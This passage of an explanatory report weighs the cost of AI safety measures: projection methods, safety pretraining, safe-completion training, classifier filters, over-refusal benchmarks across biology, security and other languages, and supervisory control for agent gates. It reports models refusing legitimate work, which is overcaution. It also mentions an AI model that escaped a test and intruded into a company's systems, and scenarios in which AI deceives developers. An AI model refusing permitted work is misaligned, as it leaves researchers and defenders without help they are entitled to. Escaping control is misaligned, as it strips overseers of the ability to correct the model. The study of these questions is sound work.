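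The first-order loss is zero because the gradient of any loss on the protected examples is a combination of their inputs, so an update that has no effect on those inputs is perpendicular to that gradient. This condition is stricter than the one in orthogonal gradient projection, which rules out only two directions among billions, and it leaves less room to improve safety. Niu and colleagues found that protecting more examples preserved general skills better but weakened safety. Because real inputs use nearly every direction a little, the team counts a direction as unused when its contribution falls below a threshold, which allows some change to the outputs on protected examples.

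### What the projections saved

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B, an open chatbot from Meta, with reinforcement learning, using a separate classifier to score the safety of its answers. The table compares this method with plain training on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with all figures in percentages. The first three rows show how often the model gave harmful answers, so lower is better.

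| Test | Before | Plain safety training | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| SORRY-Bench (harmful) | 34.2 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| ALERT (harmful) | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| AlpacaEval (following instructions) | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.6 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
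| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 |

Plain training lowered the model's school mathematics score by 13 points and its programming score by a fifth. The null-space method avoided both losses, and its largest drop was 2.9 points on AlpacaEval. The two methods differ in more than the projection, but the team also ran the same reinforcement learning without it. Without any restraint, the model became safe but lost much of its general ability. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model preserved that ability but prevented much of the safety gain.

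The results for Qwen2.5-7B support this view more strongly. The null-space method and a rival, W-DOOR, which combines refusal training with unlearning of harmful answers, both reduced harmful answers on HarmBench to 0.5%. W-DOOR lowered the MATH score from 74.8% to 37.2% and the GSM8K score from 81.7% to 57.9%, while the null-space method left them at 75.1% and 82.0%. W-DOOR was somewhat safer on SORRY-Bench, but it seems unlikely that this gain required such a large loss in mathematics. Plain safety training lowered Qwen's GSM8K score by only 1 point, but that means little because harmful answers on HarmBench rose from 13.8% to 18.3%.

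Sun and colleagues tested their projection on a newer Llama and the same Qwen model, training each by imitation and then on preference pairs. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

| Test | Llama before | Llama plain | Llama projected | Qwen before | Qwen plain | Qwen projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (resisting jailbreaks) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
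| WildChat (refusing toxic requests) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |
| AdvGLUE (distorted language tasks) | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

The projection recovered most of what plain training destroyed, but the remaining losses were larger than "almost nothing" suggests. Llama still lost 9.6 points in following instructions and was somewhat less safe than with plain training. Qwen scored lower on MMLU with the projection than without it. The method also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, although mixing in ordinary data took over four hours. A developer spends this extra time once, during training, rather than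 each time someone uses the model.

### Skills that nobody protected

A method designed to preserve certain skills will look good on tests of those skills and may do little for the rest. Two of the tests in the null-space experiment, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, draw on the same sources as the protected examples. When Sun and colleagues protected only helpfulness during Qwen's preference training, the SimpleQA score stayed at 1.9%, close to the 1.6% scored without protection. When they protected only factual accuracy, SimpleQA recovered to 3.2%, but IFEval fell to 61.7%, below the 63.2% scored without protection. Their reference examples did not cover distorted text either, and after imitation training the AdvGLUE score fell from 77.6% to 69.5% without the projection and 69.7% with it.

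Other results suggest that protecting one skill can also preserve others. Niu and colleagues protected only code on Qwen and still saw no loss in mathematics. Sun and colleagues protected only 200 school mathematics problems, and after imitation training the model scored 3.4% on SimpleQA instead of 0.8%. Arithmetic exercises seem unlikely to preserve a model's memory for trivia, so perhaps the model never lost the facts. A model that has just imitated thousands of refusals may decline to answer questions it could get right, and protecting almost any examples that contain real answers might counteract this. If so, projection broadly protects the willingness to answer, but particular skills still need their own examples.

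Neither team measured false refusals. Sun and colleagues used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, but they ran only its unsafe questions. None of the fourteen benchmarks in the null-space experiment tests for false refusals. A model could therefore keep all of its mathematical ability and still refuse to answer a nurse's question about a toxin. An experiment would be more convincing if it included harmless questions that sound dangerous and tested several skills that the researchers had no part in choosing.

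### Safety data during pretraining

Developers can also avoid damaging a finished model by starting safety work earlier, while the model is first being trained. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. About 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems face a temptation, such as deceiving their developers, and behave well. The team then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. Models trained without the documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for models trained with them. On scenarios for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

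Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal because the average score on seven ability tests fell by only 2 to 4 points, but some scores fell much more. With the documents present throughout training, scores fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy (school science) and from 66% to 55% on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). PIQA questions have two options, so guessing scores 50%, and the model lost most of its lead over chance. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training reduced misalignment almost as much, to 15.2% in the finished chatbot instead of 13.2%, and scores on these two tests fell by only 2 and 3 points. But the MMLU score fell by 6 points, compared with 2 when the documents were there from the start.

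The team could not afford to repeat the runs, so some of these results may be due to chance. Adding the documents throughout training also changed the order of the other text. The scenarios measure how a model predicts an AI will behave, which is a different kind of safety from refusing to help with a weapon. The study shows that a small amount of text can greatly change a model's behavior, but not that it does so without reducing useful performance.

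### Grading the answer instead of the request

The methods so far try to keep a model from losing ability, while OpenAI's safe-completion training addresses ability that a model has but withholds. Older safety training taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example in which both responses were wrong. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the wiring details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. It gave them when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious, although both requests were for the same information.

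The new training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a full set of wiring instructions scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, for a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the figures, points to the relevant fire-safety standards and offers to draft questions for the supplier might score 0.6 and 1. Its reward of 0.6 is the highest, so the model learns to give the most useful answer that is still safe.

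To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. On a four-point scale, its safe answers were slightly more helpful for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point more helpful for malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion model was equally safe and about half a point more helpful.

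The largest gain is less impressive than it looks, because a flat refusal earns 1 point on this scale and a refusal with some safety advice earns 2. The small gains on harmless requests are better evidence of whether legitimate users lose any helpfulness. Scoring helpfulness only on safe answers could also distort the comparison, since the two models gave safe answers to different prompts. Human reviewers avoided this problem by comparing the models' answers side by side on 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal model 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's.

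This is good evidence that a model can refuse less bluntly without becoming less safe. It is weak evidence about the alignment tax, because the main results include no tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), describes a growing body of work on informative safe answers and proposes a method that keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and alternatives.

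### Filters and the cheap first check

A separate filter doesn't change the model's weights, so its drawbacks are harmless requests blocked by mistake and extra computation. For the system in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic measured an increase in refusals of 0.38 percentage points on real Claude traffic, or 3,800 per million requests, and 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of attempted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), compared with 14% without the filter. The better-known and harder test, in which people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, was of an earlier prototype that refused far more often.

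The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), saves computation by running only a very small check on most conversations. The main model already computes long lists of internal numbers as it writes, and a probe, which is little more than a weighted sum, checks them for signs of harm. In the paper's example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system refused 0.05%.

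The probe can have a low threshold for raising alarms because an alarm triggers a further check instead of a refusal. The gate in Claude Code works the same way. The probe also makes different mistakes from the larger classifier, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone. Anthropic compared four designs, measuring computation relative to its previous system.

| Design | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attacks | Traffic refused |
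|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system (separate input and output filters) | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

If the previous system added about as much computation as the original's 23.7%, the new one adds around 0.8%. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* compares the new system with the original's 0.38% refusal rate, but the older design was already refusing only 0.073% by then. Most of the further improvement came from reading the question and answer together. The first check, which uses little computation, barely changed the refusal rate. The final system refuses more traffic than either of the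 two designs before it, in exchange for better resistance to attack.

These filters target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which helps keep the average refusal rate low. Fable 5's broader filters withheld much more. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused. In Anthropic's tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

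## The view that average scores hide the cost to legitimate users

Anthropic's latest weapons filters refuse about 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If biologists sent 1,000 of those million requests and received all 500 refusals, the filters would refuse half of biologists' requests and none of anyone else's, but the average would still be 0.05%. People who hold this view mostly accept the low averages that developers report. They object that safety layers react to subjects, vocabulary and even languages that some people use all day and most people never use, so few people are refused at the average rate.

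### Harmless questions that look dangerous

A test made up only of harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. XSTest, published in 2024, was the first test designed to catch models refusing harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It contains 250 handwritten harmless prompts, in ten categories, that look like unsafe ones. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case from its own experiments, in which an altered model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. OR-Bench then expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that those with stronger safety alignment also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

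These tests show that false refusals happen, and developers can use them to compare models. They don't measure how often ordinary users are wrongly refused, because the prompts were chosen to be hard. Chang and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-4B, on samples from both tests. It refused 55% of the OR-Bench prompts and 7% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so its measured false-refusal rate depends on which test is used.

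How much a benchmark refusal rate affects a person depends on how much of their work resembles the test. If one ordinary request in 1,000 is like an OR-Bench prompt, a 55% refusal rate on those requests adds 0.055 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which few people would notice. But if half of what a toxicologist asks is like that, the same model refuses more than a quarter of her requests.

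### Counting both kinds of mistake

Harmless prompts alone are not enough either, since a model that never refuses anything gets a perfect score on them. A model's refusals are well calibrated if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a good measure combines its false-refusal rate with its miss rate:

false-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused ÷ all harmless prompts

combined error = (false-refusal rate + miss rate) ÷ 2

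If two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, and one answers everything while the other refuses everything, both have a combined error of 50%. Deciding by coin toss would give the same error on average.

| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 60 | 31% |
| Model B | 10 | 5 | 7.5% |

A looks five times better than B on false refusals alone, but B is about four times better on the combined error, because A's low false-refusal rate comes largely from refusing few requests of any kind.

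The harmless and harmful prompts in the test should also cover the same topics. If the harmless prompts are about cooking and the harmful ones are about toxins, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every prompt that mentions a toxin, even though this would also block toxicologists' legitimate questions.

The combined error gives both mistakes equal weight, for no particular reason. Suppose A and B each receive 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one. For each harmful request, B then makes 80 more false refusals than A and prevents 0.55 more misses, or about 145 extra false refusals for each extra miss prevented. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the harmful requests are for, since it could be excellent for nerve agents and terrible for swearing.

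### Biology prompts that differ only in the target

Weidener and colleagues built RefusalBench to apply this kind of measurement to biology. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing and analyzing proteins, and the prompts in each set ask for the same work on different targets. In one set, the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to one of three targets: a human growth-factor receptor, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a *Staphylococcus* toxin that US rules restrict. In May 2026 the team gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times and had other AI models classify the answers.

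They also wrote a control of 15 prompts that any safe model should refuse. These ask outright for a way to make something more harmful, want a usable procedure, and mention no medical or defensive purpose. The team expected a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of the time, and sorted the models by how they did:

- Eight models met the standard, including all four from Anthropic, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6.
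- Seven refused between 9% and 73% of the time, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Amazon's Nova Pro.
- Three (Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2) refused once in 75 attempts.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, at 89%, fell between the first two groups. The table gives refusal rates, in percent, for some of the models. The last column is the combined error, with the human-protein prompts as the harmless half and the control as the harmful half.

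| Model | Human proteins | Restricted agents and toxins | Control | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 100 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100 | 29.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3 | 42.1 | 10.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100 | 1.5 |
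| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 49.5 |

Kimi and Mistral are both close to chance on the combined error, although a ranking by refusal rate would make Kimi look the safest and Mistral the most helpful. Kimi refuses nearly everything in this field and Mistral refuses nearly nothing, so a refusal from either is very weak evidence that the request was dangerous. Grok and Gemini do much better, which can't be inferred from their overall refusal rates (46% and 8%).

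Weidener and colleagues prefer a different score, which treats the prompts about restricted agents and toxins as the harmful half. Grok still comes first, but Gemini's combined error rises from 3.9% to 43.4%. This score seems wrong for measuring the cost to legitimate users, because those prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds tightly to a toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote. Counting every refusal of such work as a success assumes that the models should refuse it, which is the question in dispute. The control avoids this problem, although it has only 15 prompts and they do not match the harmless ones word for word.

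The averages also hide large differences between tasks within biology. On human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Structural biologists and enzyme engineers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Claude works. Refusals can do more damage when a model runs a chain of tools, because one refusal stops the whole chain. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test of agents on protein design in which three of six leading models refused every task.

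A count of refusals also leaves out answers that are only partly useful. Across 18 of the 19 models (all but Nemotron), 20% of the human-protein prompts drew a refusal, and a further 18% drew an answer that hedged, left things out or changed the subject.

### The same request in other words

If a model refuses a harmless question, a person can often reword it and try again, but this works only if the refusal depended on the wording. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) tried to measure how often refusals do depend on wording in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from existing false-refusal tests, generated five rewordings of each, and automatically filtered the results to about 10,000.

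For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it answered. They then scored each pair on how far apart the words are in meaning (drift), how differently the model predicts the words (shift), and how much the two prompts differ in overall predictability (contrast):

confusion score = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast

The refused prompt's confusion index is the average over the five neighbors. The team uses these indexes to compute three measures for the whole model: the average index, the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75 (the confusion rate), and the spread of the index (the confusion depth).

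Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B falsely refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but had confusion rates of 40.88% and 0.40%. They conclude that two models can refuse equally often while one is far more erratic.

That may well be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. The average index was 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, a difference of about 9%. The cutoff of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's, which turns a modest difference into a hundredfold one. The score also seems to be inverted. All three of its components increase as the two prompts become less alike, so two nearly identical prompts with opposite outcomes would score close to zero, even though they are the clearest kind of contradiction. It would be simpler and more convincing to count the groups of rewordings in which the model answers some versions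 and refuses others.

### Undoing a refusal

Chang and colleagues built RISA, a system that tries to correct bad refusals after the model has made them. RISA lets the model respond first and records whether it refused. It then scores how harmful the request looks, using fixed rules for clear cases and otherwise a probe of the model's internal numbers. If the model answered a request with a high score, RISA replaces the answer with a standard refusal. If the model refused a request with a low score, RISA prompts it to try again with some guidance. If the score falls between the high and low thresholds, RISA leaves the response unchanged.

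The two corrections are not equally reliable. A standard refusal always works as a refusal, but a model that tries again may simply refuse again. So

share of misses corrected = share detected

share of false refusals corrected = share detected × chance that the second attempt succeeds

If RISA detects 90% of misses and 90% of false refusals, and half of the model's second attempts after a false refusal succeed, it corrects 90% of the misses but 45% of the false refusals. Any system that adds refusals by replacing the model's text, and removes them by asking the model to reconsider, will lean towards refusing.

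In experiments on three small models and three sets of harmful prompts, RISA raised the share of prompts refused in every case, by 12 to 44 percentage points. On OR-Bench, false refusals fell for two models and rose for the third. On XSTest, they rose for all three, as the table of percentages before and after RISA shows.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful not refused | Combined error | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
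|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 → 15 | 19 → 7 | 15.5 → 11 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 → 14 | 19 → 4 | 11.5 → 9 | 6 → 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7 → 13 | 22 → 7 | 14.5 → 10 | 0 → 0 |

The combined error improved for every model, even though harmless users got more refusals (only Llama's increase is statistically significant). The two Qwen models gave almost no unsafe answers to begin with (last column), because a model can respond to a harmful question without helping, much as safe-completion training intends. RISA mostly turned those safe answers into refusals. This lowered the combined error, which treats any response to a harmful prompt other than a refusal as a miss. On HarmBench, a harder set, RISA did reduce unsafe answers. Llama's, for example, fell from 29% to 2%. Judging the content of the answer is therefore a better way to define a miss than checking for a refusal.

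### Users who write in other languages

Safety measures can also reduce helpfulness more in some languages than in others. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions that had their refusals removed. They translated harmless but dangerous-looking prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and had another model judge which version's answer was more helpful. They defined safety cost as the share of comparisons that the version without refusals won. Comparing versions of the same model helps separate the effect of refusals from weak language skills, because a model that writes poor Thai will do so in both versions.

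In most cases, the safety measures reduced useful performance more in other languages than in English. In many of these languages, they also gave less protection from harmful answers, a combination Yoon and colleagues call a double penalty. In Chinese, they gave about as much protection as in English but still reduced useful performance more in most of the models.

Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on the hardest prompts. On the others, the two versions refused about equally often, but the judge still preferred the one without refusals because its answers had more usable steps and covered more of the topic. A false-refusal rate doesn't measure this loss, and users probably wouldn't notice it because they have no second answer to compare with the first. Three native speakers checked samples in English, Korean and Chinese. When neither they nor the judge called a tie, they chose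 the same answer as the judge 88% to 93% of the time.

Qwen3-32B was an exception. The version without refusals won 57.4% of the time in English, 55.6% in Chinese, and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that had little effect outside English, so it reduced the model's usefulness less for users of those languages but also gave them less protection.

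They also trained a smaller Qwen model twice, once with 20,000 English safety examples and once with ordinary examples in their place. English again had the highest cost, at 57.9%, against an average of 41.6% for the other languages. This supports their method, because a baseline trained without the safety examples gave the same pattern as a model with its refusals removed. But the result repeats the exception, so the main finding, that the cost is usually higher for people who write in other languages, still rests on the other three models. The figures also count how often one answer beat another, not by how much, so a cost of 57% does not mean that answers were 57% less useful.

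### What people do after a refusal

None of these tests measures how real users behave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at logs of real conversations to see whether people who got a refusal sent another message. Comparing them directly with people who didn't get a refusal would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. For one model, Koala-13b, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjusting for the prompts reduced the gap to about 3 points.

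The adjustment relies on the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which means the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. In one pair from the logs, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation. Kireyev compares thousands of conversations with similar prompts and similar risk scores, which approximates an experiment without a company having to run one.

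Of the 13 reasonably precise estimates from the logs, seven showed that a refusal made people less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points, and six showed no clear effect. This drop shrank over successive versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points in the March 2023 version to 13.4 and then 9.8 in the January 2024 version. For GPT-4o it was 7.6 points among general users but 2.9 in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. The same refusals from the same model can therefore have a larger or smaller effect depending on who is asking.

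These are losses to a chatbot's owner, and they are a poor measure of harm to legitimate users. Kireyev studied only prompts that a moderation system had scored as at least slightly risky, and counted justified refusals along with false ones, so someone who gives up on a harmful request counts as a loss. Continuing the conversation doesn't show that a user was well served, either. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, people seemed more likely to continue after a refusal (though the estimate was too uncertain to rely on), and 78% of the messages they wrote next repeated or escalated the refused request. The method also can't rule out that some unmeasured feature of a prompt affects both the refusal and the user. For six of the 13 estimates, such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain away the result.

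### Security defenders

People who defend computer systems may have the strongest complaint, because their work uses the same words, code and tools as an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Unlike the prompts in XSTest, these came from people trying to get something done. The paper tested three models from 2024 and counted evasions and uselessly generic advice as refusals. By that count, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

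Refusal rates again varied widely around the overall 12.2%. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (closing off ways in before an attacker finds them) and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, but none of the requests to read logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as equivalent in meaning. That is doubtful, because a student who writes "payload" is probably doing a different task from one who doesn't. Keywords alone also don't explain the refusals, since a classifier given only the keywords and claims of authorization predicted them barely better than chance, while one that used the meaning of the whole prompt predicted them well.

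The models refused 21.8% of students' prompts that mentioned authorization, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers rewrote those prompts without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pretend to be security researchers. If so, the refusals are understandable, because anyone can claim to be authorized.

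The study included no harmful prompts, so it cannot show which of the three models was best calibrated. Llama refused least, but it might have helped attackers as readily as legitimate users. The models are also old now.

A more recent case involves a real attack, described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company, which hosts open AI models, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026 and tried to analyze the logs with leading commercial models. This meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. Antipov (2026), in a Russian news report on the incident, names the commercial models as Claude Opus and Fable.

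*The safety penalty* (Cisco Talos, 2026), titled after the security company's term for this kind of friction, identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test with its safeguards deliberately removed. Cisco Talos argues that the refusals delayed the response and that most companies could not have switched models so easily. It advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to keep a less restricted model in reserve. Hugging Face reports that switching also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on its own systems. One incident cannot show how common the problem is, but this one shows that refusals can hinder a company during an attack even when the average performance loss is low.

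Programs for verified users, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic run, are meant to reduce this cost. The company can check evidence of a user's good intent and link it to their account, so the user doesn't have to put it in the prompt, where it seems to do more harm than good. But users have to get approved before they need the help, and a student or a small company that has just discovered an intruder probably won't have done so.

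### Refusals as a chosen price

Developers can reply that many of these refusals are not mistakes. A model that receives a question about a toxin usually can't find out who is asking, and the useful answer may be the same for a vaccine researcher and a poisoner. If the possible harm is large enough, refusing both is reasonable even though most people refused are innocent. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which it deliberately launched with a wide margin.

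The argument can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, and count the harm of helping in units of the loss from one false refusal. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × harm > 1 − p

If helping with one attack is 10,000 times as bad as one false refusal, the developer should refuse whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above about 1 in 10,000. Among requests just above that threshold, the policy deliberately refuses nearly 10,000 legitimate ones for each harmful one.

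RefusalBench provides some evidence that refusals reflect deliberate choice. When the target came from a dangerous germ, such as the one that causes tuberculosis, Anthropic's models refused every request to design or model a protein but only 35% of requests to write analysis code. Even for harmless human proteins, refusals mostly became more common as the output became more directly usable. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a sign of policy rather than a crude reaction to keywords, though they cannot rule out keywords entirely.

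They are less forgiving about Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 77% of the human-protein prompts, up from 33% for Opus 4.5. Both versions refused all the prompts about restricted agents, so the team calls the change a regression. That conclusion is too strong, because their test includes no attempts to trick the model, and stopping such attempts is the usual reason for a wide margin. The test can't show whether the stricter setting made Opus 4.7 harder to jailbreak.

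The rule also depends on whether a refusal prevents any harm. If an attacker can get equally good help from another model 99 times in 100, refusing prevents only a hundredth of the harm. The 10,000 in the example becomes 100, and the developer should refuse only when p is above about 1 in 100. This is the main reason the defenders' complaint is strong. Cisco Talos says that attackers can pick an open model that doesn't refuse them, and where that is true, refusing legitimate users prevents much less harm than it seems to. The objection is weaker for biological weapons if the best open models are less useful for that work, but none of these refusal tests measures whether they are.

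Even a deliberate loss of usefulness should bring some safety benefit. The reply can justify refusing a biologist who asks about a restricted toxin. It does not justify answering one wording of a harmless question and refusing another, or giving some users both less helpful answers and weaker protection than English speakers get, as Yoon and colleagues' study found.

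## The view that minimal intervention can be defined and proved

A biologist can object that a refusal was unnecessary, but a filter trained on examples comes with no definition of a necessary refusal. Control engineers and computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s. They study controllers that monitor a machine or program and intervene to prevent accidents, and they have defined "intervene as little as possible" in several exact ways. In some cases they can prove that no safe controller could allow more actions. Researchers have begun to apply these results to AI agents, whose actions are easier to list and check than the content of a conversation.

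### Allowing whatever any safe rule could allow

Supervisory control is a theory of systems that change through separate events, such as a part arriving at a machine or a motor failing. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), asked when a controller, which they call a supervisor, can keep such a system within a set of permitted behaviors. The supervisor cannot cause events and can forbid only controllable ones. It cannot prevent uncontrollable events, such as a breakdown or a lost message. For an AI agent, the tool calls it proposes are controllable, but human decisions, outside incidents and the results of those calls are not.

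A useful supervisor has to keep the system out of forbidden states and also leave it able to finish its task, a condition called nonblocking. To find the most permissive supervisor that does both, an engineer lists every state the system can reach and then deletes some of them:

1. Delete every forbidden state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state, and repeat until there are none left.
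3. Delete every state from which the task can no longer finish without passing through a deleted state.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, go back to step 2, because an uncontrollable event may lead to one of the newly deleted states.

When neither step deletes any more states, the supervisor allows every controllable event that leads to a surviving state and refuses the rest. If the starting state has been deleted, no safe and nonblocking supervisor exists.

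The result is maximally permissive because every deletion was necessary. From a deleted state, an event that nobody can prevent might lead to an accident, or the task might get stuck, so any supervisor that allowed the system into that state would fail the safety or the nonblocking condition. Gu and Zhu prove, for their model of an AI agent, that their supervisor allows every action that any other safe and nonblocking supervisor allows, in every state the other one lets the agent reach.

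Ramadge and Wonham's later survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), gives the underlying reason that a single best answer exists. If a supervisor can enforce each of two sets of behavior, it can also enforce the two sets combined, so there is always one largest enforceable set, which they call "minimally restrictive". They warn that this fails in some extensions of the theory, for example when messages between parts of the system arrive late. Safe supervisors may then differ in what they allow, with none being the most permissive.

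Their best-known example puts a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals should move as freely as possible, but they must never share a room and must always be able to return to where they started. In the solution, if the cat leaves its room first, the mouse stays shut in and the cat can roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in and the mouse may enter only the rooms from which it can get back.

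The work of finding the supervisor grows at a manageable rate with the number of states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten machines with three states each have 59,049 combined states. Tsitsiklis (1987), in *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems*, showed that the problem becomes intractable in general when the supervisor cannot observe everything that happens. However, engineers do this work before the agent runs. Gu and Zhu's gate then only has to look up the current state in a table, so the check itself should add almost no delay.

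### An agent that releases software

Gu and Zhu apply the method to an agent that writes and releases a fix for a program. The agent plans the fix, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person for approval and starts the rollout, which puts the new version into service. An incident may freeze releases at any time, and the freeze may later end. The forbidden states are those in which the new version went live during a freeze.

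In the first design, a rollout goes live automatically when it finishes. The supervisor can refuse to start it but cannot stop it afterwards. States with a rollout in progress during a freeze must be deleted, because the rollout's completion is uncontrollable and would put the release live. States with a rollout in progress and no freeze must also be deleted, because an incident could start a freeze at any moment. The supervisor must therefore never allow a rollout to start. This makes any approval unusable and leaves the task stuck, so the states that hold an approval must be deleted too.

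The second design adds a step. The rollout finishes in a staging area, and the agent must then ask to publish it. The table gives the number of states left after each stage of the calculation.

| Stage | Goes live by itself | Separate publishing step |
|---|---|---|
| All reachable states | 30 | 32 |
| Without forbidden states | 28 | 30 |
| Without states that uncontrollable events make unsafe | 26 | 30 |
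| Without states where the task gets stuck | 24 | 30 |
| Can the agent ever release anything? | No | Yes |

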